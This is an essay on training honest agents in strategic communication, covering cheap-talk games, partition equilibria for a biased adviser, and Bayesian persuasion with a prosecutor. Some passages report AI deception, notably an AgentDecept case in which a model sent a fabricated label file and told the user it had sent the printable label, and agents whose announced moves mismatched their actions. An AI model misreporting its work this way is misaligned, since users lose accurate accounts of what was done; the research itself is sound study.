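# Training Honesty into Strategic Agents When the Game Rewards Misrepresentation

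## The question and the ideas it needs

Strategic communication is the exchange of messages between parties who each have something to gain from how the other responds. Economists have built formal models of it since the early 1980s, and AI researchers encountered the same problem when they began training programs to negotiate, give advice and play games that involve talk. In many of these situations, the party who knows more does best by misrepresenting what it knows, and listeners who expect this discount what they hear. It is unclear whether an agent can be trained both to do well in such situations and to speak honestly.

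### A seller who knows more than the buyer

A seller has one item and knows whether it is good or bad. The buyer knows only that good and bad are equally likely. A good item is worth 10 to the buyer, a bad one is worth 0, and the price is 6. The seller has no use for the item and so gains 6 from a sale whatever its quality. Before the buyer decides, the seller can say "good" or "bad".

Suppose the seller always tells the truth and the buyer believes it. The buyer then buys only good items and gains 4 on each. But a seller with a bad item earns nothing by saying "bad" and 6 by saying "good", so this seller says "good" too, and the buyer cannot tell the difference. If the buyer kept believing, the buyer would pay 6 for items worth 5 on average. Paying 6 makes sense only when the item is at least 60% likely to be good, and when every seller says "good", that chance is still 50%.

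The buyer never buys, even if sellers of bad items lie only some of the time. Both kinds of seller want only a sale, so they use only the messages most likely to produce one, and every message in use must be equally likely to do so. The buyer's confidence after the different messages has to average out to the 50% it started from, so at least one message leaves it at 50% or lower. The buyer doesn't buy after that message, and therefore doesn't buy after any of the others. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024), list this as a standard case in which talk achieves nothing because the speaker wants the same one of two actions whatever the truth is.

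Both parties lose by this. A sale of the good item would gain the buyer 4 and the seller 6. Averaged over good and bad items, honest reporting would gain the buyer 2 and the seller 3. Without it, each gets 0. A seller who had to choose before learning the item's quality would give up the ability to lie. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, notes that the ability to lie hurts both sides in the same way across a standard class of economic models.

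Game theory has general terms for the parts of this example. The seller is the sender, who knows something and sends a message about it. The buyer is the receiver, who reads the message and acts. The fact that only the sender knows, here the item's quality, is the state. The players are in a mixed-motive game, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want a good item to be sold, but only the seller wants a bad one to be sold. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect either player's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. But every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's message is unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores it.

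Cheap talk can still be useful. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, an introduction for economists, imagine a firm that must put a new employee, Sally, into a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when able and overwhelmed in the demanding one when not, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the firm can simply ask her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, her word is worthless, like the seller's. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that between these extremes a sender can credibly report which of several ranges the state lies in, but not the exact state.

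### Lying, misleading and withholding

A seller can give a buyer the wrong idea by lying, misleading or withholding, and people often call all three dishonest without distinguishing them. For example, a seller who knows that a used car's gearbox is failing lies by saying "The gearbox is fine", because a lie is a statement whose ordinary meaning the sender believes is false. Saying "I had the engine rebuilt last spring" so that the buyer will conclude the car is sound is misleading, even if the statement is true. A seller who never mentions the gearbox is withholding. "Misleading" is the broadest of these terms because it covers any message, true or false, sent to produce a false belief, and so includes most lies.

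According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the definition of lying that philosophers most widely accept requires a speaker to make a statement they believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if it turns out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this is false, but the comrade is there. Someone who makes no statement hasn't lied under this definition. Someone who misleads with a statement they believe is true hasn't lied either. For example, when Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week, she truthfully answers that Valentino has been sick for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Some philosophers would count all intentional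 deception as lying. That usage is unhelpful for training agents, because a trainer who removes false statements may still leave answers like Mary's, and describing that result requires separate words for lying and deception.

Sobel defines a lie as a message that doesn't match what the sender believes, and drops the requirement of intent. This lets one check for a lie without a theory of how the listener will interpret it. Deception is defined separately, roughly as sending a message that leaves the receiver further from the truth than some other available message would have. A lie can therefore fail to deceive, as when a seller inflates claims that every buyer discounts, or calls a bad item "good" to a buyer who ignores all talk.

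Recent tests of AI systems make similar distinctions. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine language models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, and compared what each model told the user with the record of what it had done. They separate falsification (an explicit false claim), equivocation (evasive or downplaying wording about a known problem) and concealment. An omission counts as concealment only if the model already knew the missing fact and its report implied completeness or otherwise called for the fact. In one task, the model had to forward an email with a return label that proved unreadable. One model said so. Another, which scored higher for completing the task, wrote its own text file under the label's filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

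Judging whether a message about a plan is honest takes extra care, because plans can change. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents announced their next move in a sustainability game. Without permission to lie, 44% of announcements did not match the agent's next action, and with permission the figure rose to 65%. I would not read these figures as rates of lying, because they don't measure whether the agent intended to do what it announced.

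Allowing the agents to lie raised the mismatch, almost entirely because evasive announcements rose from 17% to 34%. Outright betrayal of a peaceful promise stayed at 2% or below.

### Informative messages and honest ones

A message is informative if it gives the receiver reason to change its beliefs about the state. It is honest if its ordinary meaning matches what the sender believes. A seller who says "this item is either good or bad" is honest but tells the buyer nothing. A message can also be informative without being honest. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally and the firm would do just as well if she said "my ability is low" when it was high and the reverse when it was low, so long as the firm understood her. "Swordfish" and "sauerkraut" would work too. The payoffs depend on which job she gets and not on the words, so the game gives her no reason to use words with their ordinary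 meanings.

People start from a shared language and rarely end up there. Learning programs can. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a game in which an instructor program sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor program presses a button. Both earn 1 if red follows the triangle or blue the square. Let x be the probability that the instructor uses the words in their English sense, and y the probability that the executor reads them that way. Their expected reward is

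xy + (1 − x)(1 − y),

which is 1 when x and y are both 1, and also 1 when both are 0 and "push red" means push blue. Training that climbs this reward ends in the reversed code whenever x + y starts below 1. An executor that begins by reading the words correctly 60% of the time, paired with an instructor that uses them correctly 30% of the time, finishes by always reading them backwards. These two programs want exactly the same thing, so the drift in meaning owes nothing to a conflict of interest.

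In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. When the speaker learned from reward alone, alongside a listener that was also learning, it succeeded 98% of the time with that listener but only 50% of the time with people, which is chance. In another version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture, so everything it sent was true. One message was "Mike has a hat", but Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human listener could only guess. The trained listener chose correctly because the pair had given the message an extra meaning that isn't in the English words.

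### How agents learn to talk

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded human behaviour, which for an agent that talks means conversations. Over many examples, the training program shows the model the start of a conversation and adjusts the model to make what the person actually said next more probable. This procedure doesn't reward winning or telling the truth. A model that learns from sellers who exaggerate will exaggerate about as often as they did. In *Deal or No Deal?*, an early study of negotiating programs (2017), models that learned this way from 5,808 human negotiations wrote fluent English but bargained rather badly because they gave in too easily.

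Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward. If the seller is trained this way with a buyer who believes what it hears, calling a bad item "good" earns 6 and calling it "bad" earns 0, so the algorithm strengthens "good". This happens even if nobody wants the agent to lie and the agent has no concept of lying. Trainers commonly begin with imitation and then apply reinforcement learning, with some constraint to stop the agent's words from drifting away from human language. One such constraint is a penalty for sentences that a model of ordinary English rates as improbable. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that constraints of this kind keep messages sounding like English but don't preserve their meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues got "it is camping camping" from a speaker trained without a penalty and "mike is sitting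 on the tent" from one trained with a penalty. The second sentence is grammatical but inaccurate.

An agent can also split the work between a planner, which chooses actions by estimating their payoff, and a dialogue model, which turns the plan and the conversation so far into words. The bargaining agent in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) works this way. Its planner might choose propose(price=50), which the dialogue model might render as "The bike is brand new. Selling for just $50!" The plan includes the price but not the claim that the bike is new. The dialogue model can therefore add a false statement to an innocent plan, or use only true statements to carry out a plan to mislead. The agent in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) still divides the work, first deciding whether to ask a question or commit to an answer and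 then using a language model to word the choice. Cicero, the Diplomacy-playing system that a later section examines, also has a separate planner.

### Where honesty might go in

A trainer could start with the training data, by deleting conversations in which people lied or adding honest ones. This changes what the dialogue model learns to say. If the agent has a planner, there is also the question of what the planner can do with the sentences that remain, since an agent can convey something by choosing which true sentences to say, as the caption experiment showed.

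A designer can also change the reward. Wolitzky models a lying cost by subtracting from the sender's payoff a penalty k multiplied by a measure of the gap between the message and the truth. In the seller's case, suppose that calling a bad item "good" carries a flat penalty of k. The lie brings in 6, so once k is above 6, honest reporting is an equilibrium and good items sell again. Whoever imposes the penalty has to be able to recognise the lie, which the buyer could not do.

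An agent's design might also make it honest. A designer can decide what the planner tells the dialogue model, whether the planner may choose among several candidate messages, and which parts reinforcement learning can change. Lazaridou and colleagues froze a model that wrote captions and used reward to train only a second component, which picked one of 20 captions from the first. Speakers built this way did better with human listeners than speakers whose language could change in response to reward.

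The last place is the agent's environment. An inspector could check the item, or the rules could let a seller keep quiet but not make false claims, as one line of economic models assumes. The sender might be able to commit, which means binding itself to a rule for sending messages before it learns the state, in a way the receiver can rely on. If the problem is that words drift in meaning, agents can test one another's vocabulary. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a protocol that checks terms against events both agents observe and restricts the agents to terms that pass. The protocol cut disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. Such a test can establish that two agents mean the same thing by "good", but it doesn't stop a seller who knows what the word means from using it to describe a bad item.

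These places overlap. A fine for false advertising is part of the surroundings if a court imposes it and part of the reward if a trainer writes it into the score, but the seller's calculation is the same in both cases.

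## An adviser with a known bias

The seller in the earlier example wanted a sale whatever the item's quality, and so had no way to say anything useful. Advisers often have interests closer to their listener's. Suppose a financial adviser knows what share of a client's savings belongs in a certain fund, and the client decides how much to put in. The adviser earns a fee on money in the fund, so she wants the share to be 4 percentage points higher than is best for the client. She doesn't want it higher than that, perhaps because a client who loses a lot of money will leave. The client knows she has this bias. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, such an adviser can tell the client something about the right share but not the exact figure.

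The adviser is the sender and the client is the receiver. The state, s, is the share that is best for the client, who at first regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The adviser learns s and sends a message. The client then chooses a share, a, and the payoffs are

client: −(a − s)²

adviser: −(a − s − b)²

The client does best when a = s and the adviser does best when a = s + b, so b is her bias, here 0.04. Because the formulas square the miss, a miss twice as large reduces the payoff by four times as much, and the client's best choice is always the average of the states he still thinks possible. Neither formula includes the message, so the message is cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford allowed a much wider class of payoffs, but many applications use this simple version.

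### Why exact reports fail

If the client takes the adviser's figure at face value and the right share is 0.50, she says 0.54 and gets exactly what she wants. A client who expects this will subtract 0.04 from whatever he hears. But then she does best to say 0.58, and he ought to subtract 0.08. Whatever discount he applies, she wants to exaggerate by 0.04 more than that, so no amount of exaggeration satisfies them both.

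A cleverer code doesn't help. If the adviser's messages revealed s exactly, the client would choose a = s after each one. An adviser who sees s = 0.50 could then send the message meant for s = 0.54 and raise her payoff from −b² to 0. The same incentive to misreport exists for any bias above zero.

The problem depends on her being able to shade the figure slightly. In *Lecture 4*, the MIT slides on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) considers a version with four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, an adviser at 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because she then misses her ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, claiming the next state up would overshoot her ideal by more than the truth undershoots it, so she reports the truth. If the states are close enough together, the problem returns.

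### Messages that name an interval

The adviser can still pass on rougher information. Take a larger bias, 0.12, and suppose she says "low" when the state is below some cut c and "high" when it is above. The client chooses the midpoint of the states that fit the message: c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". In equilibrium, no adviser may gain by switching messages. This requires an adviser exactly at the cut to be indifferent, which means that her ideal share, c + b, lies halfway between the client's two choices:

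c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

The solution is c = ½ − 2b, or 0.26 when b = 0.12. The client then chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". An adviser at 0.26 would like 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. Advisers with lower states prefer 0.13 and those with higher states prefer 0.63, so none of them wants to switch. Exaggerating no longer helps an adviser because she can do it only in large steps. For example, an adviser at 0.20 would like 0.32 but can get only 0.13 or 0.63, and 0.13 is closer.

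The same reasoning gives equilibria with more intervals. Let two neighbouring intervals meet at a cut c, with length L below it and L′ above it. The client chooses c − L/2 after the lower message and c + L′/2 after the upper one. An adviser at the cut wants c + b, and is indifferent when

L/2 + b = L′/2 − b, which gives L′ = L + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one before. If two neighboring intervals were equally long, an adviser at the cut between them would prefer the upper message, and so would some advisers just below it. Lengthening the upper interval raises the client's response to the upper message until it is too high to tempt them. As a result, advice to invest little is fairly precise and advice to invest a lot is vague.

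This widening limits how many intervals fit between 0 and 1. With N intervals, the lengths add up to N times the first length plus 2bN(N − 1). Setting the total equal to 1 gives

first length = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N,

which is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is

N(b) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean "round up". Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, list the results for several biases: seven intervals at b = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At b = 1/4 the formula gives one. A second interval would need a cut at ½ − 2b, which is now 0, so nothing is left for "low" to describe. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium outcome is babbling, even though the two still agree about a good deal. When the right share is 0.9, for example, both would much rather have 0.9 than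 0.1.

No cleverer scheme does better. For any two shares that the client chooses in an equilibrium, an adviser at some state is indifferent between them, so her ideal lies halfway between the two. Only advisers at or below that state bring about the lower share, so the client, knowing this, sets it no higher than that state. The lower share is therefore at least b below her ideal, and the two shares are at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of such shares fit between 0 and 1, and the states that lead to each one form an unbroken interval. Economists call this a partition equilibrium because the intervals partition the possible states. Crawford and Sobel proved that such equilibria exist for their wider class of payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and repaired errors in the proof, but the theorem was correct.

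### What the vagueness costs

With the original bias of 0.04, four intervals fit. Their lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49.

| The state lies between | The client chooses |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 and 0.18 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 and 0.51 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 and 1 | 0.755 |

The client's expected loss is the average squared distance between his choice and the state. Within an interval of length L this average is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so the total loss is the sum of L³/12 over the intervals. Babbling leaves one interval of length 1 and a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. Full revelation would bring the loss to 0. The four-interval equilibrium at b = 0.04 has a loss of 0.0132, which is 84% less than under babbling, and the two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.12 has a loss of 0.0352, which is 58% less.

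The square roots of these losses give the client's typical errors. Without advice, he typically misses the right share by 29 percentage points. He misses by 19 points with the adviser whose bias is 0.12, and by 11 with the one whose bias is 0.04, which is almost three times her bias. He would do much better to let her decide. She would choose s + 0.04 every time, for a loss of only 0.0016, about an eighth of his loss when he hears her advice and chooses for himself. But he would have to give up the power to reverse her decision. If he could see her choice and then change it, he would subtract 0.04, and she would start exaggerating again. Wolitzky points out that cheap-talk models rule out this arrangement by assuming that the receiver cannot commit to a rule for responding.

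The adviser suffers too. In every equilibrium the client chooses the average state given the message he hears, so his choices average 0.5 across all states, just as they would if he knew the truth. The adviser therefore doesn't get the higher average share she wants, and loses b² as a result. She also bears the same loss from vagueness as the client. At b = 0.04 her total loss is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 if she could report honestly and be believed. If she could commit to a way of reporting before learning the state, she would choose complete honesty.

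### Several equilibria at once

Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias. If the client ignores the adviser, she has no reason to prefer one message to another and may as well speak at random, in which case he is right to ignore her. In the informative equilibria too, each player's behaviour makes sense given what the other expects, so neither can do better by changing it alone. The game has one equilibrium outcome for each number of intervals up to the maximum, so it has four at b = 0.04.

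| Intervals | Cuts | Client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0224 |
| 3 | 0.17, 0.51 | 0.0135 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 |

The fourth interval adds very little. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) notes that the usual name for the four-interval equilibrium, "most informative", is slightly misleading, because adding an interval doesn't simply subdivide the old ones. For example, an adviser at 0.45 says "above 0.42" when there are two intervals and "between 0.17 and 0.51" when there are three.

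Most applied work assumes that people will play the most informative equilibrium. One reason is that both players prefer it before the adviser learns the state. But she chooses her words after learning the state, when she may prefer a different equilibrium. For example, an adviser who learns that the state is 0.46 wants a share of 0.50, which is exactly what babbling gives her, but the four-interval equilibrium gives her 0.345. Chen and colleagues therefore don't find the players' earlier preference a compelling reason for the assumption.

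Game theorists often narrow down equilibria by asking what a receiver should conclude from a message that nobody was expected to send. This doesn't work in cheap talk, because messages don't directly affect payoffs, so any equilibrium outcome can occur with every message in use. The economist Joseph Farrell instead assumed that some messages are always unused, and proposed that a receiver should believe one if exactly the senders it describes would gain from being believed. At b = 0.04, the claim "the share is below 0.28" passes this test against babbling. A client who believed it would choose 0.14, and only advisers below 0.28 prefer that to the 0.50 chosen under babbling. But "the share is above 0.78" passes the same test against the four-interval equilibrium. When this game has several equilibria, Farrell's test rejects all of them.

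Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test, which an equilibrium passes if an adviser at state 0 would not gain by proving her state. With a bias of 0.04, her ideal share is 0.04. If she proved her state, the client would choose 0 and she would miss her ideal by 0.04. She misses it by 0.46 under babbling, 0.17 with two intervals and 0.047 with three, so in each of these equilibria she would rather prove her state. With four intervals, the client chooses 0.005 and she misses by only 0.035, so she would not. Only this equilibrium, the most informative one, passes. Chen and colleagues prove that the same result holds generally under a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic game meets.

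The intuition behind the test is that a client who worries about overstatement has little reason to doubt an adviser who claims the lowest possible state. This argument isn't conclusive, since under babbling an adviser at 0.1 would also gain by passing herself off as 0. Chen and colleagues offer firmer support by adding to the game either a small chance that the adviser always tells the truth and the client always believes her, or a small penalty for lying. As the chance or the penalty shrinks to zero, only equilibria that pass the test remain, provided that advisers with higher states never send lower messages (and, with the penalty, that the client never answers a higher message with a lower share). Without that proviso, the result for the small chance of honesty and belief fails, at least when states, messages and actions are finite in number. They don't know whether the result for the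 penalty also fails.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) builds the proviso into the game. The players share an ordering of messages from low to high, and both must respect it. Each player then repeatedly adopts the best response to what the other did last. From any starting point, this converges on the most informative equilibrium, as long as the game has enough messages and meets the same regularity condition. Babbling breaks down because the ordering gives unused messages a meaning. If every adviser sends the middle one of three messages, the client has to read the bottom one as state 0 and the top one as state 1, and advisers whose state is near 0 or 1 start using them. The result depends on the shared ordering, which Gordon and colleagues assume rather than derive. Best responses are also much tidier than the trial and error of a learning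 algorithm.

Economists are still proposing new tests. Sémirat (2025), in *Selecting equilibria in single peaked, single crossing sender-receiver cheap talk games*, offers one that picks out a single outcome when the sender has finitely many possible states. None of these arguments shows that real advisers and clients will reach the most informative equilibrium. It is safer to treat that equilibrium as the most a sender can convey in equilibrium, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues do when scoring language models that play the adviser. A sender who conveys less may be in one of the other equilibria.

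### Whether a true interval is honest

An adviser who knows the state is 0.30 and says it is "between 0.18 and 0.51" believes what she says, so she hasn't lied. She hasn't misled the client either, because he concludes only that the state could be anywhere in that interval, which is all her message supports. He also knows that she has withheld the exact figure.

Under Sobel's test, a message is deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver closer to the truth, so a true statement can sometimes be deceptive. An adviser at 0.19 also says "between 0.18 and 0.51", and the client chooses 0.345. If she had falsely said "between 0.01 and 0.18", he would have chosen 0.095, which is closer to 0.19. Judged by the client's choice, her true statement deceives him. The same happens whenever the adviser and the client would prefer different messages, which is when the state is less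 than b above a cut. At b = 0.04, this covers 12% of all states.

Her words don't have to be true, just as Sally's didn't when she told the firm about her ability. In the version by Gordon and colleagues, an adviser with an upward bias ends up using only the highest messages available. If she could name any multiple of 0.1 from 0.1 to 1, she would say only 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1, and she would say "0.9" whenever the true value was between 0.18 and 0.51. Almost everything she said would be false if taken literally, but the client would learn exactly as much as he does when she truthfully names the interval.

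So an adviser in this game can avoid false statements without lowering her payoff, provided the client understands the language she is using. But a trainer who rewarded an agent only for its payoff would have no reason to expect it to avoid them. Avoiding false statements also wouldn't lead the adviser to reveal more.

### What the model leaves out

The adviser speaks once and the client chooses once. A real client might later learn what the right share was, compare it with the advice, and take his savings elsewhere. Repeated dealings can support much more honesty than a single meeting. If the two can also pay each other, exact reports can be part of an equilibrium even when neither cares much about the future.

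The model also leaves out the ordinary meanings of words, and some real clients will take "0.54" to mean 0.54. Such trust is safe only while the bias stays small. In this example, a trusting client ends up with s + 0.04 every time and loses 0.0016, surprisingly less than the 0.0132 that a suspicious client loses in the best equilibrium.

The client also can't check anything the adviser says. Chen and colleagues show that the effect of checking depends on what the adviser can prove. If she can prove only that the state is no higher than it really is, the most informative equilibrium survives and the others disappear. If she can prove that it is no lower, all vagueness disappears. An adviser with the highest state proves it to get a higher share. Clients then expect lower states from advisers who offer no proof, so the advisers just below her prove theirs too, and so on down to 0. A rule against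 false statements would also end the adviser's vague intervals if the client could rely on it, because "at least 0.90" would then be as good as proof.

Finally, the client knows the size of the bias. He needs it to work out where the cuts fall, because two advisers with different biases can mean different things by "high". Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite recommender systems that pursue engagement and sales assistants that pursue purchases, and few users could say how large either bias is. The game changes further when the client is unsure whether the adviser is biased at all. If some advisers always tell the truth, a biased one can pass as one of them by sending the figure that an honest adviser would send in a higher state. Chen and colleagues report that the client may then respond to a higher figure with a lower share.

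The model also has a single adviser who speaks about a single quantity. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods of unknown quality and a buyer who will take at most one. Like the seller in the earlier example, she wants a sale whatever the truth is. But she doesn't care which good she sells, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. When the goods' values and the buyer's alternative are all drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, her honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

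## A prosecutor who commits in advance

The adviser in the last section chose her words after learning the right share. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who chooses a rule for sending messages before learning the facts and can't depart from it. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible.

The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge counts convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and the law requires him to report its full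 outcome.

### The best rule for the prosecutor

An investigation that settled every case would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and sometimes does so when the defendant is innocent. Let q be the probability that an innocent defendant gets the result "guilty". After that result, the judge's belief in guilt is

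0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q),

which is at least 0.5 as long as q is no more than 3/7. With q = 3/7, she convicts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

No rule can make the judge convict more than 60% of the time. Her belief that the defendant is guilty must average 0.3 across the possible results, and she convicts only when it is at least 0.5. If she convicts with probability p, then 0.5p can't exceed 0.3, so p is at most 0.6. A rule reaches that limit only if it leaves her belief at exactly 0.5 when she convicts and leaves her certain of innocence when she acquits.

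The judge understands all of this and knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent, yet she still convicts 60. She decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone, so the investigation changes her beliefs without making her decisions more accurate.

The prosecutor doesn't lie in this version, because he truthfully reports the result of a test that he chose for its false positives. If he knew who was guilty and told the judge "guilty" or "innocent" according to the same rule, he would lie about 30 of every 100 defendants, although the judge would know how often he lied. He could avoid these lies by saying "convict" or "acquit" instead, and the verdicts would be the same.

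### The same game without commitment

Now suppose the prosecutor knows the truth and can say anything. Under the rule, he should report 40 of the 70 innocent defendants as innocent, but he would lose a conviction each time, so he calls them guilty too. The judge then hears "guilty" about everyone, her belief stays at 0.3, and she acquits them all. A subtler code would fail for the same reason the seller failed in the first section. Babbling is the only equilibrium outcome, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero.

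That seller would earn 3 on average by committing to honesty, but she could earn more by committing to call every good item "good" and two thirds of the bad ones "good" as well. A buyer who heard "good" would then be 60% sure the item was good and just willing to pay. She would sell five times out of six and earn 5 on average, while the buyer's average gain would fall from 2 under honesty to 0.

### A biased adviser who could commit

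The adviser, as the last section mentioned, would commit to complete honesty. The reason lies in her expected loss, which is

E[(a − s − b)²] = E[(a − s)²] − 2b E[a − s] + b².

The client always chooses the average of the states that fit the message, so a − s averages zero and the middle term disappears. The adviser's expected loss is therefore the client's expected loss plus b². No rule for sending messages changes b², so the adviser wants the rule that minimises the client's loss, which is to report s exactly. This holds for any size of bias. Even an adviser with a bias of 0.5, who can convey nothing by cheap talk, would commit to complete honesty if she could.

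Vagueness hurts the adviser exactly as much as it hurts the client, but the prosecutor loses nothing if the judge is less sure of guilt than she could be, because a belief of 0.9 wins him no more convictions than a belief of 0.5. Full honesty would make the judge surer about some defendants than a conviction requires, and he would lose convictions of others that he could have won by leaving her less certain.

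Kamenica and Gentzkow show when an adviser's incentive to be honest disappears. In their example, a lobbyist decides what study to commission for a politician, who sets policy at her best estimate of the socially ideal level, s. The lobbyist's own ideal is αs plus a constant. The constant acts like the adviser's bias, and they call the loss it causes a sunk cost because no study can change it. The choice of study depends only on α, which measures how far his ideal moves when the right policy moves. Suppose α is 0.4 and a study would reveal that the right policy is 0.10 higher than expected. The lobbyist wants policy to rise by 0.04. Disclosure would overshoot that by 0.06, while leaving policy unchanged would fall short by only 0.04, so he prefers no change. He commissions no study whenever α is below 1/2 and a fully revealing one whenever it is above, as it is for the adviser, whose α is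 1.

A designer who gives an agent the power to commit can't count on it to be honest. The agent might commit to full honesty, a calculated mixture or silence, and the distance between its ideal action and the listener's is a poor predictor of which it will choose.

### When a trained model counts as committed

A committed sender fixes its rule in advance, and the receiver knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow give two real examples: a school's grading policy, and clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before enrolling patients. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game*, find the assumption natural in communications engineering, where a designer chooses an encoding based on the statistics of the source and uses it repeatedly. A trained model with fixed weights looks much like this. If its users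 could also inspect how it turns facts into messages, it would come close to a committed sender.

But frozen weights don't guarantee that the model has learned the rule a committed sender would choose. Suppose a model plays the prosecutor and trains against a judge that always convicts on "guilty". Every "guilty" earns 1, so the model learns to say it about every defendant. Training would favour the 3/7 rule only if the judge adjusted to each new version of the prosecutor before the reward was calculated.

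A planner that recomputes the best message each time has the same problem. Its code may be fixed and open to inspection, but the code picks whichever message serves the planner best once the facts are known. A judge who read the code would learn to ignore the messages. Cicero, which replans during a conversation, is closer to this kind of sender than to the prosecutor who announces his investigation in advance.

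Real commitments are often only partly reliable. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022), Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin let the announced rule bind with probability x. Otherwise the sender says whatever suits it, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. An unbound prosecutor always says "guilty", so innocent defendants get that report at a rate of at least 1 − x. The judge will convict on a "guilty" report only if that rate is at most 3/7. If x is at least 4/7, the prosecutor can keep his 60% conviction rate by announcing a more honest rule to offset his lies when unbound. At x = 4/7 the rule has to be completely honest. Below 4/7, even a completely honest rule isn't enough, and convictions drop to zero.

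The receiver can gain when the sender's commitment is weak. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is more than 75% sure that the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise. If the bank always resists political pressure, the leader asks for a report that is right three times in four. Investment then averages 1.5, but the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank resists only two times in three, the leader has to ask for a fully revealing report to be believed at all, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues also cite Min (2021), who shows that in Crawford and Sobel's model, any positive chance that the adviser's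 commitment binds makes both her and the client better off than cheap talk does.

### Receivers who see only a record

Users of a trained model can rarely see the rule it follows, but someone may be able to count its outputs. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) suppose that the receiver sees only how often the sender uses each message, as when a university publishes its grade distribution. The sender can then cheat only by swapping messages between cases. The prosecutor cares only about the number of convictions, so he gains nothing by swapping a guilty defendant's result with an innocent one's. His 3/7 rule therefore remains credible, but it still doesn't help the judge.

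A used-car seller with the same numbers fares worse. In this example, 30% of cars are good, and the buyer wants to be at least 50% sure that a car is good. The seller would ideally pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, or 60% of all cars. But she gets some value from a good car she doesn't sell, so she would fail the good cars and replace them with an equal number of additional bad ones, keeping the pass rate at 60%. A buyer who foresees this swap won't buy any of the cars.

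The biased adviser reports honestly under this kind of monitoring. If her reports have to be spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the true shares are, she must offset each exaggeration with an understatement elsewhere. If she swaps her reports for two states a distance d apart, her combined loss rises from 2b² to 2b² + 2d², so she prefers to report both honestly. Lin and Liu prove a general version of this for senders who, like her, gain more from a higher action when the state is higher.

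A judge can't tell how many messages are wrong by counting them. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), the judge estimates the prosecutor's rate of false reports from a limited sample, and one sample size is best for the judge. More data isn't always better, because if she knew the rate exactly, she would face the 3/7 rule again.

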